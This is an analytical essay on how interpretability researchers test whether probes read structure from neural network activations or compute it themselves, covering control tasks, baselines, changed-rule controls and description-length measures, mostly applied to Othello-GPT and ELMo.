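High selectivity is better evidence, but it makes only one kind of shortcut less likely. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend that every probing study report control tasks, and write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That claim is stronger than the method can support. ELMo builds its word vectors from letters, so a probe might learn that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs. That rule would help with the real tags and hardly at all with the random ones, so the probe would be selective even if the network had encoded only spelling.

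The rule that gives a disc's colour from its relative label and turn parity is also general, since it applies to every square in every game. A probe can apply this rule without memorising anything, so its ability to memorise random labels is at best indirect evidence about whether it applies the rule.

Hewitt and Liang offer selectivity as a diagnostic tool for building intuition about what a probe can do, and they set no threshold above which a network counts as representing something. Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes for the layers of image networks, had compared probes to thermometers, which are supposed to report a temperature without adding anything to it. Hewitt and Liang prefer to think of probes as "craftspeople", whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

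### Two layers in a different order

Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers is the clearest use of the diagnostic. Several earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from the first layer than the second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity on both layers and on an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. The table gives their results for linear probes, with control accuracies calculated from the other two columns.

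| Vectors | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The second layer was 0.6 points less accurate on the real tags but 5.4 points more selective. Nonlinear probes showed the same reversal, with selectivities of 4.5 on the first layer and 8.8 on the second. The first layer is closer to the input, so words are probably easier to identify from its vectors, and a probe can use a word's identity to guess its tag. The first layer may be slightly more accurate for this reason, rather than because it represents grammar better. Hewitt and Liang present this as an alternative explanation and leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

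Probes on ELMo's second layer were only 0.3 points more accurate on the real tags than probes on the untrained network, so on that measure alone training would seem to have added almost nothing. But they were 10.5 points less accurate on random tags. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer must rely on properties that emerged in training. That goes a little too far, since a linear probe could still learn 65.2% of the random tags there, but the difference is a good reason not to treat the two sets of vectors as equivalent.

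The reversal doesn't hold for every probe. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear edge probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, although they write that every type of probe was more selective on the second.

### Does a control task measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this claim in *Probing via Prompting*, where they compared ordinary probes with a new method that has no separate classifier. (This Li is not the first author of the Othello study.) In the new method, they learned a sequence of artificial words that, when placed before a sentence, led the language model GPT-2 itself to output the label.

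They measured selectivity in the usual way and also ran every method on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, where a good probe should fail. The first two columns below show percent accuracies on the trained network, and the last two show them on the random one.

| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, control tags | Random, real tags | Random, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
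| Nonlinear probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Selectivity and the random-network check rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. Prompting was the least selective method on the trained network, with a selectivity of 19.80, compared with 24.43 for the nonlinear probe and 40.81 for the linear one. But it also learned the least from the random network, where it barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.58%).

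Li, Cotterell and Sachan traced the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn random tags. Under that assumption, a probe should learn the tags equally well from any network. But when they replaced the trained network with the random one, control accuracy fell for every method, from 48.75% to 35.76% for the linear probe, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

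This is a fair objection to the slogan, but less so to the method. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that the probe has to identify each word from its vector, which is easier with some vectors than with others, and their comparison of ELMo's layers relies on this difference. The probe has to supply only the random table of tags. When two probes read the same activations, word identity is equally available to both, so a difference in control accuracy reflects a difference between the probes. Prompting is a special case because it uses GPT-2's own layers for the control task.

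Selectivity is less reliable for comparing networks or layers. Control accuracy can fall because the network has replaced word identity with something more abstract, or because its vectors are harder to learn anything from. The random GPT-2 illustrates the second possibility. The linear probe's selectivity there was only 3.08 because it did badly on both tasks, not because it memorised well. Selectivity is therefore informative only alongside the accuracies on the two tasks.

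### Choosing what to randomise

A control task also requires choosing which items get a fixed random label. For tagging, words are the natural choice because memorising words is the obvious shortcut. Belinkov points out that the choice is less clear for properties of whole sentences, because sentences rarely repeat. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proposes keeping the original labels and changing the representation instead, for example by removing the context from a word's vector. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two methods lead to nearly the same choice of probe.

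Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, show how much the choice can matter. They studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied the model's internal state at each word or word fragment of this reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the states.

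For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes averaged a score of 0.836 over 25 sets of questions. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. But states from early in the reasoning are more likely to be recovering than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting only a state's position, just as a tagging probe could rely on word identity.

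Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls. The first gave every state at a given position the same random label. Probes scored 0.615 on this task, for a selectivity of 0.221. The second shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual states. Probes scored 0.552 on this task, for a selectivity of 0.284. The same probes therefore have a different selectivity under each control. The first control measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for positions, and the second measures how well it could score from the positions' real success rates alone. The second more directly addresses the concern that prompted the experiment.

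Some other recent control tasks are much less useful for checking the probe. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigned each question its own random answer from A to D. It concludes from selectivities above 25 points that its results aren't an artefact of the probes. But if the test questions are new to the probe, it can't predict their random answers, so control accuracy will be about 25% however much the probe can memorise, and selectivity will just be accuracy on the real task minus chance.

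*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains its probe on shuffled labels but tests it on the real ones. A probe that memorised every shuffled label would still score at chance, so this control can reveal a mistake in the evaluation but not an overly powerful probe. The study also trains a classifier on the text alone, without activations. This comes closer to Hewitt and Liang's original concern because it shows how much of the answer is available without the network. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), which uses probes to look for signs that a model has trained on test questions, also uses both random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences in the text.

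Researchers can also try to remove the shortcut instead of measuring it. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained linear probes to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word. They used different words for training and testing, and argued that this made control tasks unnecessary because a table of memorised words is useless for new ones. Separating the words does rule out memorising whole words, and a probe trained on a control task with one random label per word would have scored at chance. But language models often split words into fragments, and different words can end in the same fragment. A probe could have learned that words ending in "ss" contain at least two s's, so separating the words doesn't rule out every kind of memorising.

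Complete Othello games almost never repeat, so a probe would gain little by memorising them. A control task for Othello therefore has to assign its random labels to something smaller that recurs.

### Selectivity and use

Selectivity compares the accuracies of two probes on frozen activations. It doesn't take the network's output into account, so no choice of control can show that the network uses what a probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on sentences that all had the same value of some grammatical property. The property couldn't help with the networks' task because it never varied, but probes could still learn to predict it from the networks' activations.

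Even when a network uses a property, the layer where a probe reads it most accurately may not be the layer where it matters most. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained probes to read quantities that sequence models have to track, such as how many brackets are open. In every pretrained model in the study, probes were most accurate several layers after the layer where removing the information most damaged the model's performance.

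## Which controls separate the network's work from the probe's in Othello?

The true board affects a probe's accuracy in several ways, which makes it hard to say where that accuracy comes from. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) traces three causal paths from the hidden state behind a dataset to a probe's accuracy. In Othello, that hidden state is the board. It determines which moves are legal in the network's training games, and it supplies both the probe's training labels and the answers in its final test. Only the first path runs through what the network has learned.

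Researchers have tried two controls on Othello-GPT: probing an untrained copy and predicting the board without any network. They seem to have tried two others, random labels and changed rules, only on other networks.

### An untrained copy of the network

Li and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. The table compares error rates for absolute labels, in percent, at five of the eight layers.

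| After layer | Untrained, linear | Untrained, nonlinear | Difference | Trained, linear | Trained, nonlinear | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 1.2 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 25.5 | 2.1 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 26.0 | 2.3 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 18.7 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 26.2 | 2.5 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 20.5 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 2.5 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 18.5 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe reduces its error by at most 2.5 percentage points on the untrained network, but by up to 20.5 on the trained one. The nonlinear probe has the same design and labels in both cases, so if it could work out flips from any encoding of the moves, it should have done well on both networks.

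Up to the seventh layer, the nonlinear probe recovers the board more accurately from each successive layer of the trained network, but slightly less accurately from deeper layers of the untrained network.

A probe needs very little information to reach an accuracy of about 73% on a random network. If it recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc, it would be right on 46.9% + 0.5 × 53.1% = 73.5% of squares. Li and colleagues note that even a random network preserves some information about the moves.

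The untrained-network control has a weakness, because the untrained network gives the probe a rather poor record of the game. With small random weights, an attention head gives nearly equal weight to all earlier moves, so it adds something close to an average to the current vector. An average preserves which squares have been played but loses most of the order, which is needed to work out the flips. A trained network might have a much better record of who played where and when without having computed the flips, and the probe could then do more of that computation itself.

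So the untrained-network control rules out a probe that can compute the board from just any encoding of the moves, but not one that finishes a computation the trained network has begun. If Nanda's explanation is right, the nonlinear probe did this in 2022 by converting relative labels, which only the trained network supplied, into colours.

The network trained on championship games was much better than the untrained network at finding legal moves but worse than the one trained on synthetic games. The lowest error rates of the nonlinear probes follow the same order: 25.4% for the untrained network, 9.4% for the championship network and 1.7% for the synthetic one. We would expect this pattern if the networks, rather than the probes, computed most of the board state, although championship games also differ from random ones in ways that might affect the probe.

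#### A puzzling second baseline

Nanda and colleagues also report a linear probe on a randomly initialised network, but its accuracy is 33.9% to 37%, compared with 71% to 73% for Li and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues' figures are too low for a working baseline, because always answering "empty" would give about 47% and their own most-common-colour baseline gives 61.8%. Changing from absolute to relative labels couldn't explain the low accuracy, because the empty squares are the same in both codings.

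Nanda and colleagues don't give a reason. These may be error rates in a table of accuracies. The accuracies would then be 63% to 66.1%, which is at least above 61.8%, though still below Li and colleagues' results. Alternatively, the probe may never have trained properly, or they may have applied a probe fitted to the trained network. Either might leave its accuracy close to the 33.3% expected from guessing at random among three states. Their code is public, so it should be possible to find out.

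Li and colleagues' baseline is safer to use, but it covers only absolute labels. So neither study has a reliable untrained baseline for the most important result, the linear probe's 99.6% accuracy with relative labels.

#### Making the probe wider

Li and colleagues suggest that their nonlinear probes improved with more hidden units because a larger probe can "capture more knowledge" from the activations. But a larger probe can also do more of the computation itself, so the probes would be expected to improve with size under either explanation.

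Li and colleagues used the same probes to measure how accuracy depends on how long a square has been in its current state. With a moderate number of hidden units, the probes were most accurate on squares that had kept their state for an intermediate length of time. They take this to mean that the network encodes recent changes with uncertainty and later loses information about old ones. It could equally mean that squares that changed very recently or long ago are harder for the probe to decode.

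A width test is more informative when it compares different labels on the same activations. Garg's probes gained nothing from a hidden layer when the labels were relative, so with absolute labels the hidden layer probably helps by converting relative labels to absolute ones rather than by computing flips.

### Predicting the board without the network

An untrained network contains an unknown mixture of information about the moves. Garg instead chooses exactly what information to allow and measures how accurately it predicts the board. This accuracy is called the floor, and the accuracy that the full input would allow is the ceiling. The gap between them, called the headroom, is the range in which a probe's accuracy can show that the activations contain more than the chosen information.

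In general, let T be the quantity to predict and O the restricted information. Garg defines the floor as

ρ²(O) = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

This is the largest share of the variation in T that any predictor could explain from O. The ceiling ρ²(I) has the same definition, with the full input I in place of O. A probe whose score is R² then has the normalised score

U = (R² − ρ²(O)) / (ρ²(I) − ρ²(O))

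A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the floor, and a score of 1 means it reaches the ceiling. For categories such as black, white and empty, Garg uses accuracy instead of these shares. The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1 because the list of moves determines the board.

Garg built three floors, none of which involves computing a flip. Each adds information to the one before. The table gives the floors for absolute labels and the percentage of the headroom that each probe recovers. The floors for relative labels are almost the same, at 0.62, 0.66 and 0.81.

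| Information allowed | Floor | Nonlinear, absolute | Linear, absolute | Linear, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square and the number of the move | 0.62 | 72% | 33% | 96% |
| Also, whether the square was one of the last four played and by whom, and its distance from the last move | 0.66 | 68% | 24% | 96% |
| Also, whether anyone has ever played the square, who did, and how many moves ago | 0.80 | 45% | −30% | 92% |

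The lowest floor agrees with the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got from the same information. The highest is equivalent to assuming that no disc ever changes colour. This gives the correct colour for 64% of occupied squares, so a disc's original colour is a useful but unreliable guide to its present one.

Take the nonlinear probe with absolute labels, which was 89% accurate in Garg's test. Above the highest floor, its normalised score is

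U = (0.89 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.45

A probe with 89% accuracy therefore recovers less than half of what flips add to the board. The linear probe with relative labels was 99% accurate and recovered 92% of the headroom. Garg concludes that Othello-GPT represents the effects of flips linearly in the relative coding.

#### How far to trust the percentages

The 45% says as much about Garg's experiment as about Othello-GPT. Garg sampled eight positions from each of 1,000 games and fitted each square's probe on only about 4,700 positions, and warns that the normalised scores are lower bounds for this reason. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe, with much more data, was 98.3% accurate. Put into the same formula with the same floor, that gives

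U = (0.983 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.92

The comparison is rough, since the test games differ and more data might also raise the floor. But it suggests that most of the missing headroom in Garg's result is due to the shortage of data.

The score of −30% means that the linear absolute probe did worse than a prediction from a record of who placed each disc, even though the activations very likely contain that record. One reason is that Garg's best floor uses gradient boosting, a method built from many small decision trees. It can combine who placed a disc with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. When Garg used linear methods throughout, the floor fell to 0.762, compared with 0.745 for the probe, and the normalised score rose to −7%. The probe still shows nothing beyond disc placement, but the large negative score mostly reflects the limits of linear probes.

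Garg also gave linear probes the placement record and the activations together. With relative labels, accuracy rose from 0.808 with the record alone to 0.989 with both, but with absolute labels it stayed at about 0.77.

Normalised scores also depend on which positions go into the test. After four moves, 56 of the 64 squares are still empty, so a floor that recognises empty squares is at least 87.5% accurate without any information about colour. Early positions therefore leave the probe little room to improve on the floor, and a sample with many of them will raise the accuracy of both.

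#### A stronger floor

Garg acknowledges that a floor with some way of approximating flips would be higher and would lower the normalised scores. This matters because even the highest floor uses only the square's own history and the distance to the last move, whereas whether a disc has flipped depends on nearby moves. If the opponent has recently played on both sides of a disc, it is more likely to belong to the opponent now.

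A linear probe on the activations might beat Garg's floor by taking a weighted sum of the moves on neighbouring squares, even if the network hasn't computed any flips. Such a sum seems unlikely to classify 99% of squares correctly, since a flip depends on an unbroken row and on the order of the moves, but one could measure its accuracy.

Chawla and colleagues used a suitable baseline to study a different question. They trained linear probes to predict which of two games a network was seeing, and compared them with a linear probe on the raw input. The raw input had a separate entry for every combination of move and move number, so it preserved the full sequence of moves. Probes on the activations after the first four layers predicted the game no better than the raw input did, but those after layers 5 to 8 reached about 90% accuracy. A linear probe trained to predict the board from the same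 kind of input would show how much a weighted sum can recover without any network, but none of the Othello studies discussed here reports one.

Garg's method doesn't always support the claim that a network represents something. Gurnee and Tegmark had used linear probes to report that the language model Llama 2 represents the locations of places. Garg predicted the same coordinates from fragments of the places' spelling. For places around the world, the floor was 0.61 and the probes reached 0.88 and 0.91 on two sizes of the model. For places in New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the probes reached only 0.22 and 0.36, so they provide no good evidence of a map of the city. The large gap between Othello-GPT's relative probe and its floor is therefore informative, even if the floor could be higher.

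### What would a control task look like?

No one seems to have published a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense for Othello-GPT. The closest experiment is probably Jiang's, on networks that track simpler hidden states, such as how many brackets are open. Jiang gave each sequence the full set of labels from a different sequence. Probes trained on these labels did no better than guessing from the position in the sequence. Their accuracy on the bracket task was 24.2% to 24.3%, compared with 100% for probes trained on the correct labels.

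The same method would be easy to use for Othello by training the probe on one game's moves and another game's boards. But the moves would carry no information about those boards, so the probe could do no better than guess the most common state of each square at each point in the game. That guess is about 62% accurate, which is Garg's lowest floor. The control wouldn't show how well the probe can memorise, because the labels would contain nothing that it could memorise and apply to new games.

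#### Random labels for moves and positions

A control task in the original sense needs random labels attached to something that recurs. In Othello, the obvious choices are the last move and the position in the list:

- **Last move.** For each square, draw a random state for each of the 60 possible last moves. Whenever a game reaches D3, for example, the label for square A1 might be "white", whatever the actual board.
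- **Position in the list.** For each square, draw a random state for each of the 59 move numbers. After move 20, the label for A1 might always be "empty". This corresponds to one of Mehrafarin and Konstas' controls.

Everything else would follow Hewitt and Liang's recipe.

Both tasks would probably be too easy. The residual stream starts with a vector for the last move and a vector for its position. Othello has only 60 moves, and 60 random vectors in a 512-dimensional space are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear probe can assign any label to each move. As long as the last move remains readable, the probe could get nearly every random label right, and its selectivity would be about zero. Hewitt and Liang's task was much harder for a linear probe because English has many thousands of words.

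Drawing a separate label for every combination of last move and move number would better distinguish linear probes from large nonlinear ones. This gives up to 60 × 59 = 3,540 labels per square, though some combinations can't occur (only four first moves are legal, for example). A linear probe has too few weights to memorise thousands of arbitrary labels from 512 activations, but a large nonlinear probe might learn many of them.

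The results would still need careful interpretation because control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, as Li, Cotterell and Sachan found with GPT-2. In Othello-GPT, accuracy might fall in later layers simply because the network no longer keeps a clear record of the last move.

#### Selectivity would have missed the problem

If Nanda's explanation is right, even a well-designed control task would probably not have exposed what went wrong in 2022.

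On that explanation, the nonlinear probe needed as few as two to four hidden units per square to convert relative labels into colours. A probe that small couldn't memorise anything like 3,540 random labels, so its control accuracy would be low, but its accuracy on the real board could be very high. It would then be highly selective, and so a good probe by Hewitt and Liang's criterion, even though it computed the colours itself.

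Selectivity isn't designed to detect whether a probe is converting relative labels into colours. Hewitt and Liang write that it measures a probe's ability to make "numerous output decisions" independently of the property under study. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* points out that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. The conversion to colours takes almost no memorising.

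The easy versions of the control task could also give the opposite error. Under the last-move control, the linear relative probe might have a selectivity close to zero because it could memorise the control labels, even though it does much less computation than the nonlinear absolute probe. The nonlinear probe would then look better, although it was computing part of the board state itself.

A control aimed at this particular problem would keep the real board and randomise only the conversion. For each move number k, draw a random sign t(k), either +1 or −1. With m defined as before (+1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's), label a disc "black" if

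m × t(k) = +1

and "white" otherwise. Empty squares keep their label. In the real absolute coding, t(k) is simply +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. With random signs, Othello-GPT has no reason to have computed the answer.

If a nonlinear probe did about as well with random signs as with the real colours, that would show the probe can do the conversion itself. Somewhat lower accuracy with random signs would be harder to interpret. Whose turn it is might just be easier to read from the activations than an arbitrary sign, because the network uses the alternation of turns for other purposes.

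### Changing the rules

The random-sign control replaces one rule with another of the same form and trains a new probe on the original activations. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) introduces a general version of this idea for a language model that writes programs.

#### A robot whose commands change meaning

Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs that control a robot on an 8×8 grid. The robot can move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. In the training data, each program followed five pairs of grids showing the robot's world before and after the program ran. After training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

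The training text never showed the states between the start and the end of a program. Jin and Rinard trained probes to recover these intermediate states from the model's activations as it wrote each command. The probes predicted which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved from its starting point and whether there was an obstacle in front of it.

As in Othello, the activations might contain only a record of the inputs, here the starting grid and a list of commands, and the probe might have learned to run the program. Jin and Rinard call this the "syntactic record" hypothesis. They argue that randomly labelling each state can't test it, because random labels don't follow from the commands in any systematic way. Even a probe that could run programs perfectly would fail to predict them.

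They therefore changed what the commands mean:

1. Take the programs the model has already written, along with the activations it produced while writing them.
2. Reassign the meanings of the commands. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In another, called "adversarial", all five commands change, so that "turn right" means move forward, for example, and "move" means turn left.
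3. Run the same programs from the same starting grids under the new meanings, and record the new states.
4. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the original activations.

If the activations contain only a record of commands, the new probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original probe learned the old ones. If the model has already computed the robot's position under the old meanings, the new probe has a harder task, because it must either convert that position into the new one or compute the new one from whatever record of the commands remains.

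Jin and Rinard require the new rules to reuse existing meanings, rather than add new ones such as jumping diagonally, and to leave the way commands combine unchanged. Otherwise the new task might simply be harder to learn. The table shows their results for the robot's current state, as the geometric mean of the accuracies on the three properties, in percent.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
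|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Accuracy fell for every probe, which counts against the idea that the activations contain only a record. The gap in accuracy between the original and swapped meanings also grew as the model got better at writing correct programs. Early in training, when the model produced only a few different programs, probes for the original meanings seemed to do well, but probes for the swapped meanings did just as well. The control therefore correctly showed that this accuracy came from the probe.

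#### How strong is this evidence?

The size of the drop doesn't measure how much the network contributed. With left and right swapped, the most powerful probe lost only 1.7 points. The robot's new path mirrors the old one unless it meets an obstacle, so a probe can read the original position and reflect it. A small drop may mean that the activations contain only a record of the instructions, or that the probe can easily convert the original answers into the new ones.

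The larger drops for the adversarial meanings are hard to interpret for a different reason. Four of the five commands turn the robot in the adversarial language, compared with two in the original, so there are more turns to track. This might also make the task harder for a probe that ran the program from a record.

The grids in the prompt may also give the original probe an advantage. They show where the robot ends up under the original meanings but not under the new ones, and the final position is a useful clue to where the robot is shortly before the end. Jin and Rinard treat the record as equally useful to both probes, which may not be quite true.

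#### What MetaOthello could add

The method should carry over to Othello. An experimenter would keep the games and activations, replay the games under different flipping rules, and train a new probe on the resulting boards. MetaOthello, Chawla and colleagues' set of Othello variants, includes a good candidate called NoMidFlip. It has the same opening position and test for a legal move as standard Othello, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in an outflanked row. If Black outflanks four white discs, the two in the middle stay white.

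NoMidFlip doesn't quite satisfy Jin and Rinard's first condition, because its rule isn't a rearrangement of existing rules. But it is about as complicated as the standard rule and uses the same information. Simply rearranging the squares could make a worse control. For example, if each game were replayed in mirror image, any probe could read the resulting board by swapping left and right, so accuracy wouldn't fall even if the network had computed the real board.

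The two boards agree on every empty square and wherever moves have flipped only short rows, so overall accuracy would hide most of the difference. The test should count only occupied squares where the boards disagree. On those squares the NoMidFlip disc always has the opposite colour, so a probe that simply read the standard board would get every one wrong. A new probe could do well only by finding other information in the activations. The test should also use only games that are legal under both sets of rules.

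Chawla and colleagues don't report this experiment on a network trained only on standard Othello. Their closest result comes from a network that had learned both standard Othello and DelFlank, in which a move removes outflanked discs. On games legal in both, layer 5 probes for the standard board were about 99% accurate, while probes for the DelFlank board were about 67% accurate on the same activations.

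Unfamiliar activations, and not just the changed rules, may partly explain why the DelFlank probes did badly. Chawla and colleagues trained the probes on ordinary DelFlank games and didn't retrain them for this test. Games that fit both sets of rules are extremely rare among those games. The paper estimates that only about 19 in 20 million would still be legal in standard Othello at move 10.

Adding a vector to the activations at layer 2 to push the network towards DelFlank then raised the accuracy of the same DelFlank probe at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%. The moves were also unchanged, so unless the added vector itself made the squares easier to read, the difference must come from what the network did between layers 2 and 5. A comparison between two separately trained probes can't show this as directly.

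Chawla and colleagues have also released networks trained on a single game, which would allow a better experiment than Jin and Rinard's. One could give the same games to a network trained on standard Othello and another trained on NoMidFlip, then train probes for both boards on each network. If the probes did all the computation, each board should be about as easy to read from either network. If the networks did it, each board should be easier to read from the network trained on its rules. One board might be harder to read in general, but that would affect both networks and wouldn't produce this second pattern. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, so it would be sensible to train a few more before relying on a small difference.

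Such an experiment could show that the network had computed the flips. But if the probe's labels were absolute, it wouldn't show whether the network or the probe had converted "mine" and "yours" into black and white.

| Control | Result for Othello-GPT | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Error of 25–26% with nonlinear probes, compared with 1.7% at best after training | A probe that computes flips from any encoding of the moves | A probe that finishes what the trained network has begun |
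| Floor without the network | 0.80 from disc placement; the linear relative probe recovers 92% of the headroom | Accuracy that comes only from knowing who placed each disc | Better shortcuts, such as adding up nearby moves; flips computed by a nonlinear probe |
| Control task | Apparently never run | A probe that relies on memorising labels for moves or positions | A probe that applies a short general rule, such as converting "mine" to black |
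| Changed rules | Apparently never run on a network trained only on standard Othello | Activations that contain only a record of the moves | How much the network contributed; who converted the labels |

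## Must a probe be simple for its success to count?

If Li and colleagues had used only linear probes in 2022, no probe could have converted "mine" and "yours" into black and white. But they would probably have concluded that Othello-GPT does not represent the board, which is also wrong. A weak probe is less likely to compute the board itself, but more likely to miss a representation that the network already has.

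Many researchers still prefer simple probes, while others favor always using the best probe available. They disagree largely because they want probes to measure different things. A probe can estimate how much information the activations contain about the board, or how easy that information is to use.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues argue against limiting probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

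I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit on it. The probe's average cross-entropy equals H(T | R) plus an error term, which is never negative and shrinks as the probe's probabilities approach the true ones. Apart from sampling error, subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore never overstates the information R carries about T, and a better probe gives a closer estimate.

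Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task from a representation only if the information is there. They also object to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure because it favours probes that are bad at memorising. Knowing a language, they argue, involves a lot of memorising.

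Their other argument uses the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. For any function c,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

A network's activations are computed from its input, so they can't contain more information about a property T than the input does. They can contain less, but if every input produces different activations, they contain exactly as much. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the language model BERT's representation of a sentence contains as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. If so, we would learn something about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

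Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's. But when they estimated how much information the vectors contain about part-of-speech tags, the estimate was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, even though they trained 50 deep perceptrons for each estimate and kept the best. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag, while the probe on fastText left 0.23.

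Pimentel and colleagues attribute these impossible results to limited training data. Even their strongest probes therefore partly measured how easy each representation was to learn from. They acknowledge that "ease of extraction" matters and ask for a rigorous definition of it. They point out that counting a probe's layers doesn't provide one, because a perceptron with a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough.

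### Othello is the limiting case

A list of Othello moves fully determines the board, whereas a sentence can be grammatically ambiguous. If T is the state of a square, the conditional entropy H(T | moves) is 0, so the moves contain all H(T) bits of information about it. If 46.9% of squares are empty and the rest are equally likely to be black or white, H(T) is about 1.53 bits for an average square.

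Othello-GPT's activations can contain at most 1.53 bits about the average square, and an untrained copy's activations very likely contain that much. With random weights, two different games will almost certainly produce at least slightly different vectors, and an ideal probe could use the difference to identify the game and replay it. An encrypted list of moves would also contain 1.53 bits about the average square. The amount of information therefore can't distinguish a network that tracks the board from one that stores the moves or one that has learned nothing.

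Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes did far better on the trained network than on the untrained one. The probes had the same design on both networks, so the networks must hold the information in different forms. Mutual information does not measure this difference, and by that standard the gap shows only that the probes on the untrained network were poor. Finding out what Othello-GPT learned therefore requires measuring something about the form in which it holds the information.

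The argument for strong probes still holds for negative results. A weak probe can fail even when the information is present, as linear probes did in 2022.

### Charging for the probe's complexity

One way to measure ease of extraction is to allow any probe but count its complexity as a cost. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain this through a problem of communication. Alice and Bob both have a network's activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps because likely labels take fewer bits to send. But Bob also needs the probe, so the total cost is

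description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe

If the activations have a clear structure with respect to the labels, a simple probe is enough and the total description length is small. Voita and Titov calculate this length in two ways. One of them, the variational code, includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and uses fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise. Training with this code also removes hidden units that add more bits than they save.

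The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe to compress the next batch, which brings the total to 0.2%. They retrain and continue, roughly doubling the data each time. If there are K possible labels and t₁ of them in the first batch, the length in bits is

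L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next batch | probe trained on all earlier batches)

A probe that learns from few examples saves bits early, so the online code rewards representations that are quick to learn from.

Voita and Titov tried both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. The table shows their results for the online code, with lengths in thousands of bits.

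| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, no context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. (Voita and Titov write that the random tags took at least twice as many, but this is true only of the contextual layers.) The variational code shows that the random tags take more bits because they need a larger probe. The probe started with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers. On the first contextual layer, it kept 55 and 35 of them for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

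Description length also depended less on the design of the probe than accuracy did. Voita and Titov tried ten designs on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

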